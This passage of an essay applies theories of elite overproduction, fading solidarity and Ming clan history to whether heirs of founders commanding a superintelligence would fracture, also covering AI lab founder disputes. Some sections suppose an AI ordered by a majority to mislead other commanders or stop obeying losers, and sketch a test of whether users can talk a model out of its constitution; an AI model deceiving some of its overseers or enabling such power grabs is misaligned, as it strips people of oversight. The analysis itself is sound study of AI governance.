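| Britain since 1960 | Wages, unions, age structure, unrest | Same version of the model |
| Japan to 2050 | Separate measures for people, elites and state | A separate index, with the forecast still to be checked |
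| Early Rome | Population, land, reforms | Rough estimates of new families reaching high office |
| Qing China | Population, state finances, rebellions | Population growth compared with stagnant positions |

### Who counts as elite

In Persuasion, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin switches between two claims. One is that too many Americans expect to be well off. But the median household income of Americans with a bachelor's degree was $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households, and graduates were no more likely to be in jobs beneath their qualifications than thirty years earlier. The other is that too many people want rare positions such as senator, professor or famous novelist. Mounk replies that this has always been true. New history PhDs outnumbered job openings about as badly in the 1970s as they do now, and American unrest was falling at the time.

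He does not deny that disappointed graduates can be dangerous. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Some faced unemployment or unskilled factory work, and student protests brought down the president that April. By contrast, an American who fails to become a professor can usually get a decent job doing something else.

High incomes don't fully refute Turchin's theory, which is about the gap between what people expect and what they get. A well-paid university administrator who wanted to be a famous historian may still be bitter. But to show that such disappointment is growing, researchers would need to measure people's expectations, which Turchin and Korotayev's model does not include.

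Francis Fukuyama, quoted by Mounk, complains that Turchin defines the elite sometimes as the richest 1%, sometimes as the richest 10% and sometimes as everyone with a degree. The definition also varies in research on past societies. Hoyer and colleagues describe ordinary people as 90–95% of the population, which implies an elite of 5–10%, whereas Turchin's simulation of the years before the Civil War started with an elite of 1% of townspeople. A researcher who can choose the definition after the event will nearly always find some group that was growing too fast.

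Measures of conflict are just as flexible. Mounk points out that in Turchin's data for four northern states, events such as riots peaked around 1825–35 and then declined, although pressure in the model rises steeply in the 1850s. Turchin had compared the model with deaths in political violence, which did rise before the Civil War. Both measures of instability are reasonable, but they move in opposite directions. Ortmans and colleagues recount a related criticism of Goldstone's book that the economist Timur Kuran made in 1992. He argued that after a revolution, people notice the facts that fit it and forget the rest.

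Mounk also says that the new American counter-elite, such as Steve Bannon and Kash Patel, has little in common with unemployed academics. These are odd examples to use against Turchin. Bannon is a former Goldman Sachs banker and Patel is a lawyer, and Turchin thinks surplus lawyers are especially likely to lead revolts. But it is hard to think of an ambitious political outsider who couldn't be called a frustrated elite aspirant.

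Turchin has answered several critics. When the blogger Scott Alexander looked for signs that he had cherry-picked his data, Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that his variables all follow from the theory. This is true of broad categories such as the number of elites, but the theory doesn't define who belongs to the elite. In *On Testing Theories in History*, a reply to the historian Bret Devereaux, Turchin wrote that his main test has been the United States since 1789, where the records are good. He also told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the ability to measure things that are hard to quantify, such as culture, improves as science develops.

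He concluded from the century after the Black Death that a surplus of elites can outlast popular distress and prolong disorder, and he and Korotayev also think this applies generally. If so, that would be good evidence that elites matter in their own right. But checking it requires people who know the individual societies well, and few of them have tried. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026), a historian who likes the approach and thinks his profession is missing out, found that almost no historians cite Turchin's books. Even a survey written for an ancient history journal to introduce this kind of work had only 16 citations, nine of which came from its authors, Turchin, a colleague or the field's own journal.

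### Graduates and AI

Turchin's most recent worry is that AI will turn many educated people into a counter-elite. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, he argues that earlier machines mostly replaced people with little power to resist. Working horses are the extreme case, since they could not resist at all, and their number in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960. Men without degrees have fared badly since the 1970s but lacked leaders. Lawyers, by contrast, know how to organise, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law.

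America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 per thousand in 2010. With population growth, this meant about 570 lawyers for every seat in Congress in 1970 and 2,300 in 2010. Most lawyers don't want to sit in Congress, so this exaggerates the competition. Lawyers' starting salaries have also split into two groups. About a quarter of the reported salaries for new law graduates were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with hardly any in between, and many graduates owed $160,000 or more. Turchin expects most of the lower-paid group to become failed aspirants. He cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. AI systems were far weaker then than they are now.

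Turchin expects a "huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade, and says a surplus of elites usually leads to revolution, civil war or both. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) makes a similar argument. As remedies, Turchin suggests state-created jobs, policies that stop wealth from flowing upward and, apparently half in jest, colonising the solar system. He opposes restricting access to universities, a proposal that came up in France in autumn 2026 when *Le Monde* ran a debate on his theory.

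Some early signs of the trouble he describes have appeared. Outside the Beltway's *The AI Is Taking Our Jobs* quotes the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as saying that conditions for recent graduates had "deteriorated noticeably", with 5.8% of them unemployed. Law school applications were rising sharply at the same time, so young people were responding to a shortage of good jobs by training for a profession that AI threatens. But AI may not be the main cause, and 5.8% is far below South Korea's rate in 1960.

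Turchin also attributes Zohran Mamdani's victory in the 2025 election for mayor of New York to the anger of educated people in insecure work. If he is right, they acted on their frustration by voting. People have less reason to fight their rulers when they have a fair chance of replacing them at the next election.

### The Ming founder's descendants

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, offers a more direct test because it left counts of the ruling family's heirs over two centuries. Its founder, the Hongwu emperor, was born a poor peasant and wanted none of his descendants to be poor. He had 26 sons, and he promised every male descendant in the male line a title and a yearly allowance of grain. A first-rank prince received 10,000 shi (a shi was about a hundred litres). Rank and allowance fell with each generation in most branches of the family, but even a man of the lowest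 rank was due 200 shi a year for as long as the dynasty lasted. Guan and Li, in *China's GDP in the Ming Dynasty*, put average income at about 800 litres of wheat a year, so the lowest allowance was roughly 25 times the average income.

In return, the clansmen could not hold government office, farm or trade. They had little to do except have children, and each son brought another allowance. One prince reportedly had a hundred sons. The scholar and official Xu Guangqi collected the totals in the early seventeenth century:

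| Date | Living members of the clan |
|---|---|
| Founder's reign, 1368–98 | 58 |
| Yongle reign, 1402–24 | 127 |
| About 1567 | 28,000 |
| 1594 | 62,000 |
| 1604 | At least 80,000 |

The Ming imperial clan grew from 58 to 28,000 members in about 170 years, doubling every 19 years. If a surplus of heirs were enough to cause conflict, the Ming princes should have fought more often as the clan grew.

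Ming princes became less of a military threat to the emperor as the imperial clan grew. The worst revolt came when the clan was tiny. The dynasty's founder died in 1398, and his grandson succeeded him and began removing the other princes, his uncles. One of them, Zhu Di, rebelled in 1399, captured the capital three years later and became the Yongle emperor. According to a textbook from W. W. Norton, the founder had already cut the princes' allowances and taken control of their garrisons, but Zhu Di evidently still had enough soldiers to start a war. As emperor, he took troops away from the other princes. Only three more princes led serious revolts, in 1426, 1510 and 1519, and each lost within about six weeks. In the dynasty's last 125 years, when the clan was at its largest, no prince led an army against the emperor.

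The stipends may have helped to keep the peace, but clansmen often did not receive them. *Poverty in the Imperial Clan* (Ha, 2026) examines 143 petitions for larger stipends between 1411 and 1490, by which time the clan had outgrown what the state could pay. Poor clansmen could be violent, and in 1604 a group of them killed the governor in Wuchang, but they mostly wrote petitions. If the stipends had been what kept them loyal, one would expect more revolts as the arrears grew.

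The princes' lack of soldiers probably mattered more. They lived in separate cities and needed permission to travel. The prince who rebelled in 1519 had bribed officials to give him back his family's guards. The succession rule also helped. When an emperor died childless in 1521, the court gave the throne to a thirteen-year-old cousin, and none of the other princes fought him for it.

In 1562 an official named Lin Run told the emperor that the clan was due 8.53 million shi a year, about a third of the land tax and more than twice the 4 million that the provinces shipped to Beijing. Shanxi province owed its princes 3.12 million shi but kept only 1.52 million of its revenue for local use. Henan owed 1.92 million and kept 843,000. Even if the two provinces had spent all the revenue they kept on the princes, they could have paid less than half of what they owed.

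But the stipends were probably not the main reason the Ming ran out of money. Guan and Li find that the army took 60–90% of central government spending from the middle of the dynasty. In *邊鎮糧餉*, a study of the northern garrisons between 1531 and 1602, Lai (2007) largely agrees with an old saying that frontier defence destroyed the Ming. Central spending excludes most of the stipends, which the provinces paid. Yet on Guan and Li's figures all taxes came to only 3–10% of the economy, so if the stipends took a third of taxes, they came to about 3% of the economy at most. The Ming could have afforded them by taxing more, and might still have gone bankrupt fighting on its frontiers if it had stopped paying them.

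Rebels took Beijing in 1644 and the emperor hanged himself. His relatives held out in parts of the south for another seventeen years, but they no longer all accepted the same emperor, and some of them had armies again. In late 1646 two of them both claimed the throne and went to war with each other in Guangdong. A few weeks later the Manchus, who were conquering the country, captured one of them in Guangzhou.

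## Would the heirs of the founding commanders split into factions?

The later Ming princes posed little threat to the emperor, probably because they had no soldiers. The founding commanders' heirs would have no soldiers either, since machines would do any fighting. But some of the heirs might have a vote on what the machines do, and the others could hope to get one.

Nobody has tested the four views on heirs like these, so applying them means going beyond what their authors published.

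| View | Published claim | Inference for the heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Fading solidarity (Ibn Khaldun) | People who won power together hold together, and those who grow up with it do not | The grandchildren would distrust each other even if there were enough seats |
| Elite overproduction (Goldstone, Turchin) | When claimants outnumber positions, some turn on those in power | Splits would depend on how many descendants have a claim |
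| Succession rules | Members stay together if they know who is next and what everyone else gets | The heirs would hold together if none of them could break the rule |
| Lock-in | AGI could keep almost any goal or institution in place for millions of years | The heirs would have little to fight over if the founders fixed a goal, and a great deal if they fixed only obedience |

More than one of these inferences could be right. The commanders' grandchildren might distrust each other and still follow a rule that none of them can break.

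### Twelve founders and their descendants

Suppose twelve founders each hold one seat on the committee that commands the superintelligence, and the number of seats never changes. Suppose also that everyone with a claim to a seat passes that claim on to the same number of children, and that nobody marries a descendant of another founder.

| Generation | One child inherits | Two children inherit | Three children inherit |
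|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Children | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Grandchildren | 12 | 48 | 108 |
| Great-grandchildren | 12 | 96 | 324 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 12 | 192 | 972 |
| Claimants per seat in the last generation | 1 | 16 | 81 |

If people stopped ageing, the founders could still hold all twelve seats after four generations. With three heirs per person in each generation, 1,440 living descendants would be waiting for a vacancy.

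The claimants would also be less closely related with each generation. Siblings share about 1/2 of their genes through family descent, first cousins 1/8, second cousins 1/32 and third cousins 1/128. In the last generation of the three-child case, each person has two siblings, six first cousins, eighteen second cousins and fifty-four third cousins among the claimants. The other 891 claimants are not relatives. Ibn Khaldun would have cared more about whether these people had ever met than about how many genes they shared, but few people know as many as fifty-four third cousins.

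The rule for filling seats determines whether relatives are allies or rivals. If each founder's line keeps its own seat, a claimant's rivals are her siblings and cousins, as they were for the early Ottoman princes. If all 972 people can compete for all twelve seats, her relatives are her most likely supporters, and each line has a reason to vote as a bloc.

The two older explanations give different answers when only one child inherits. Each seat has only one claimant, so there is no surplus of heirs to cause a split. But by the third generation, the committee consists of twelve unrelated people who have never faced danger together, and Ibn Khaldun's theory predicts that they will split anyway. There is still a surplus if members have other children who resent the rule. If each member has three children and one inherits, 24 people miss out in every generation.

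Marriage between the lines would slow the growth in claimants, because two claimants who marry have one set of children instead of two. If the founders' children and everyone after them married only within the group, the last generation would have about 120 claimants instead of 972 if each couple had three children, and 24 instead of 192 if each had two. Many claimants would then have relatives in other lines, so the lines would be less obvious factions.

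### When machines do all the work

If machines did all the work, the relative wage *w* in Turchin's equations would fall to zero. His formula for elite mobilization potential, EMP = *e*²/(*s*(1 − *λw*)), would then become

EMP = *e*²/*s*

where *e* is the elite's share of the population and *s* is the number of government posts per head. For a population of a given size, rivalry would depend only on the numbers of claimants and offices. This version is an extrapolation, though a simple one.

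With *λ* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, the original formula gives an EMP of 2*e*²/*s*. The end of wages would double the elite's income, which would halve EMP at first. But if the number of claimants doubled every thirty years while the rest of the population and the number of posts stayed the same, EMP would return to its old level after fifteen years. If the number of claimants tripled every thirty years, EMP would return to that level after nine and a half years.

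The equation for entry into the elite, *μ* = *μ*0(*w*0/*w* − 1), breaks down at very low wages. With *μ*0 = 0.002 and *w*0 = 1, a relative wage of 0.01 would send about a fifth of the population into the elite every year, and a wage of 0.001 would send in twice as many people as there are. The reasoning behind it also fails, because Turchin's commoners get rich by hiring cheap labour, which nobody can do where there is no labour to hire and the founders command the machines. If people enter the elite only by birth, the equation must be dropped, and the elite's share grows at the difference between its net birth rate (births minus deaths) and everyone else's.

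The mass component of the political stress index also contains 1/*w*, so it would become infinite as *w* fell to zero. The index would then show unlimited pressure from the population, even though people could do very little to rulers guarded by machines.

Ordinary people would presumably still get something to live on. Turchin notes that slave owners decided what slaves consumed and that Soviet planners decided how much of the country's output went to consumers. Commanders of a machine economy would likewise set the public's allowance, and its size would be another thing their heirs could disagree about. If the public received a share *a* of output, EMP would be *e*²/(*s*(1 − *a*)). Giving away 90% would therefore multiply EMP by ten, even if the remaining tenth were more than the whole world produces today.

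This odd result arises because the formula compares elite incomes with average output per person, so making everyone a thousand times richer would leave EMP unchanged. That is reasonable if heirs care about how they rank against each other. If they mainly want comfort, abundance should satisfy them, and it would be better to drop the income factor and count claimants per office. In the three-child case, EMP rises 6,561-fold over four generations under the full formula, while claimants per office rise 81-fold.

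Abundance might also reduce the number of heirs who want office. With 192 heirs and twelve seats, there would be no surplus of candidates if fewer than one in sixteen wanted a seat, but with 972 heirs it would have to be fewer than one in 81. If one heir in twenty wanted a seat, two-child families would produce about ten candidates and three-child families about 49. So even if abundance left most heirs with no desire for office, there could still be enough rivals for a fight.

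### What the machine does when orders conflict

An heir who wanted power would have to get it through whatever arrangement the founders left for giving orders. The table compares four such arrangements, mostly by inference, because little research exists on how they would work among commanders.

| Form of command | What factions would fight over | What the machine does with conflicting orders |
|---|---|---|
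| One ruler | The succession, and who explains the ruler's wishes | Follows the latest order, or its best guess at what the ruler wants |
| Majority vote of twelve | Votes, appointments and the agenda | Follows seven or more, and needs a rule for ties |
| Unanimity | What counts as a new order, and what happens without one | Continues with the last order that everyone accepted |
| Divided computing power | Shares, and priority on any shared computers | Each share obeys its owner, so the machines may work against each other |

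Even a single ruler can give conflicting orders. He might get drunk, tell the machine to cut down a forest, and regret it in the morning. A machine that does exactly what he says would cut it down, while one that tries to do what he wants would have to choose between his drunk and sober wishes. His children and ministers would therefore compete to explain what he meant, especially if he became old and confused. After his death, they would fight over who replaces him.

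Under majority vote, seven of the twelve members can do anything the rules allow, which may include expelling the other five. In the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a committee of twelve shrinks to seven or eight, depending on whether votes are exactly equal. A smaller faction can also control the majority. If seven members agree to settle every question among themselves first and then vote as a block, four of them can decide for all twelve. If those four make the same arrangement, three can, and so on down to two.

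**Unanimity** protects the heirs from each other, since nobody can be outvoted, but it makes decisions very hard to reach. If each member independently accepts 90% of proposals, all twelve will accept only 28% of them, while a majority will accept nearly all. A member who likes things as they are can block every change, and one who doesn't care can sell her consent. The founders would have to decide in advance what the machine does when the members can't agree, and this would be the most important decision.

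If each founder owns a twelfth of the computers, no heir has to ask the others before giving an order. But shares become unequal if families follow different inheritance rules. After four generations, the heir of a family that always left everything to one child would have 81 times as much computing power as each heir of a family that always divided its share among three. The weaker heirs would have a reason to pool their shares. If the heirs shared all the computers instead, they would fight over whose work ran first, because an heir who got results early could use them against the rest.

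Dividing the machine also increases the number of people who can do serious damage alone. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use such a machine to wreck the world if nobody could stop them. The chance of having at least one such person is about 0.1% among twelve owners and 9% among 972. This arrangement is the most likely of the four to lead to war, because the losers of an argument would still have machines that obey them.

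### Whether the machine could mediate

A superintelligence might be a very good mediator. If one heir cares about the oceans and another about Mars, it could probably find a bargain that gives each nearly everything they want.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out how a machine should serve several people who have different wishes and different beliefs about the facts. They look for a policy that nobody could change to benefit one person without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that such a policy gives each person's wishes a fixed weight when everyone has the same beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights don't work when beliefs differ.

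In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet on the color to an even split.

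The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, one red cake changes them to 90% and 10%. After three red cakes, Alice has 99.9% and Bob has 0.1%.

Founders might accept this, because each expects to be right. But Bob's daughter would inherit a weight of 0.1% because of her father's predictions, and she would have good reason to join anyone who wanted to scrap the arrangement. Critch and Russell assume that the owners choose the machine's policy once, knowing each other's beliefs, and that the machine then follows it. If the machine still took new orders, the winners could tell it to abandon the bargain whenever the bargain stopped suiting them.

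No bargain can give two people the same top position at once, but the machine could organise turns. With 972 claimants for twelve seats, one-year terms would give each person a turn every 81 years, and one-month terms would give each a turn every six years and nine months. This might satisfy many of them, provided nobody in office could cancel the rotation.

The mediator would also have to be independent of the people it mediates between. If seven members can give it any order, they can tell it to mislead the other five.

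### Quarrelling without an enemy

Ibn Khaldun thought that a decayed dynasty could survive if nobody attacked it. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could stop Poland-Lithuania's parliament from passing anything, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. Its neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the country between 1772 and 1795. A committee that commanded the only superintelligence could be just as paralysed and still survive, because it had no neighbours to take advantage of it.

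But heirs who had no enemies, and so could not lose power to outsiders, would also have less reason to settle their quarrels. The Gulf ruling families Herb describes settle theirs partly because they could lose the throne in a long fight. A winner who did not need the losers' help would also have less reason to compensate them.

How long a divided group lasted would therefore depend on what a faction could do with the machine. Under a unanimity rule, or a constitution that the machine enforced against everyone, the heirs might dislike each other for centuries without anyone losing a seat. If the machine obeyed whoever was in command, a split could end within hours, with the winners ordering the machine to stop obeying the losers. The regime would survive with fewer people in charge, and if only one was left, his children would eventually have to settle who succeeded him.

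### Splits among the founders of AI laboratories

The founders of AI companies are the nearest existing case, and several of them have already quarrelled about who would control an AI more capable than people. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2017, its founders agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published this, but some of the founders' emails support it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes one in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They were also uneasy about Sam Altman, the other candidate for chief executive. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails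 reveal a long history of mistrust*, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Altman testified in 2026 that the other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Altman recalled Musk saying that control should maybe "pass to my children". Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to tell this story.

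Musk resigned as co-chair of OpenAI in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Seven other leaders left to found Anthropic. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, partly because of concerns Sutskever had raised. Sutskever then changed his mind, Altman returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026).

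The former partners have since quarrelled over access to AI models. After Musk's company SpaceX bought the coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models, citing a lack of trust (The Information, *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*). This did limited harm because Cursor could use other companies' models.

Musk founded xAI with eleven other people, all of whom had reportedly left by the end of March 2026 (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Earlier that month, Musk had said that the company "was not built right first time around" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). Anthropic's seven founders have had no comparable public split. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, each founder held stock worth more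 than $20 billion, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost.

The parallel with heirs is weak because all of these people are founders, and none of the three companies has passed to a founder's children. OpenAI's founders also had two candidates for one post, no agreed rule for choosing between them and no history of shared danger, so their quarrel fits all the explanations for why groups split. Founders of ordinary companies fall out over money and control too, and journalists write more about those who do than about those who get along.

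A founder who loses an argument at an AI company can leave and start another company, as Musk and Anthropic's founders did. Members of a committee that commanded the world's only superintelligence could not leave and build a rival. This might make them more willing to compromise, but it would also make losing an argument much worse.

Company leaders also still depend on their staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 unless the board brought Altman back. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. If a superintelligence did the research, its commander could ignore the researchers.

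### Ibn Khaldun and writers on AI

Writers on AI have said much more about how a small group might seize power than about how its members would get along afterwards. They point out that concentrating power makes the top positions more worth fighting for. Some would rather have thousands of people in command than a handful, because people with different values can trade with and challenge each other, though they accept that this also makes conflict more likely. Others think the question will probably never arise, because a superintelligence that reliably does what anyone wants is so hard to build that a failed attempt would kill everyone, including its makers.

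Several writers have borrowed from Ibn Khaldun, usually to warn that AI-driven scams and social media will destroy the trust that holds a country together. *Navigating Human Disempowerment* (Ali, 2024), an essay written for a course on AI governance, comes closer to the question of heirs. Ali reads Ibn Khaldun as saying that groups exist because their members need each other, so the greatest danger to a group is a member who can do everything alone. Ali was mainly thinking of powerful machines, but the argument applies very well to a commander with an obedient superintelligence.

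Ali also doubts that founders can bind their successors. In the essay, an invented official named Evelyn Hartley runs an agency that regulates AI. If she permanently banned automation without "proper human oversight", her successors, or she herself a few years later, could keep the wording but decide that almost anything counts as proper oversight. Ali concludes that founders can preserve their ideas only by living forever without changing their minds, which would leave them unable to cope with new circumstances.

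This objection works well against written rules, but less well against the copied minds that Finnveden and colleagues proposed for interpreting them. Ali considers using language models to speak for the dead and worries that they would be biased or make things up. A faithful copy of a mind would avoid much of this, but only if the heirs had to consult it and obey its answer. If they could choose when to consult it, factions would fight over that choice instead.

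Ali also suggests spreading powerful machines so widely that everyone still needs everyone else, but does not endorse the idea because the machines might then fight endlessly. The same risk is the main objection to giving each heir a share of the computers.

### Where the views disagree

Ibn Khaldun's theory and the theory of elite overproduction differ most clearly on groups that have one heir for every seat. Historians could look for hereditary ruling councils that stayed about the same size, and count how often members tried to expel or kill each other in each generation. If such attempts became more common without a surplus of heirs, that would favour Ibn Khaldun's theory. Family firms would provide many more cases, though with much less at stake.

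People also disagree about whether careful selection can replace shared danger. Ibn Khaldun thought that followers who joined after the victory would be less loyal, but people who design self-renewing boards hope that members can choose successors who will work well together. Charitable foundations and universities have long had such boards. Researchers could use their minutes to check whether later cohorts split into lasting blocs more often than earlier ones, after allowing for changes in size and wealth.

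The views also differ on whether abundance would help. If most heirs stop caring about office once they are rich and safe, even a large family may have fewer candidates than seats. Researchers could measure what share of the heirs to very large fortunes seek control of the family company or run for office. At one in a hundred, no family in the example would have more candidates than seats, while at one in ten, both of the growing families would.

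Whether succession rules would hold depends partly on engineering, because the machine would have to enforce them against its own commanders. Researchers can already test this on a small scale by giving an AI system a constitution and several users with conflicting orders, then checking whether the most senior user can persuade it to break the rules. If it breaks them, that would be evidence against relying on the machine, but if it follows them, that would be weaker evidence in favor, because a future commander might be able to retrain the machine instead of arguing with it.

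The lock-in view requires founders who are willing to give up some of their own power by fixing a goal or a constitution that they cannot later set aside. We cannot test by experiment whether they would. The best early sign would be what the builders of the most capable systems write into them, especially whether the rules about who may give orders also bind the people who wrote those rules.
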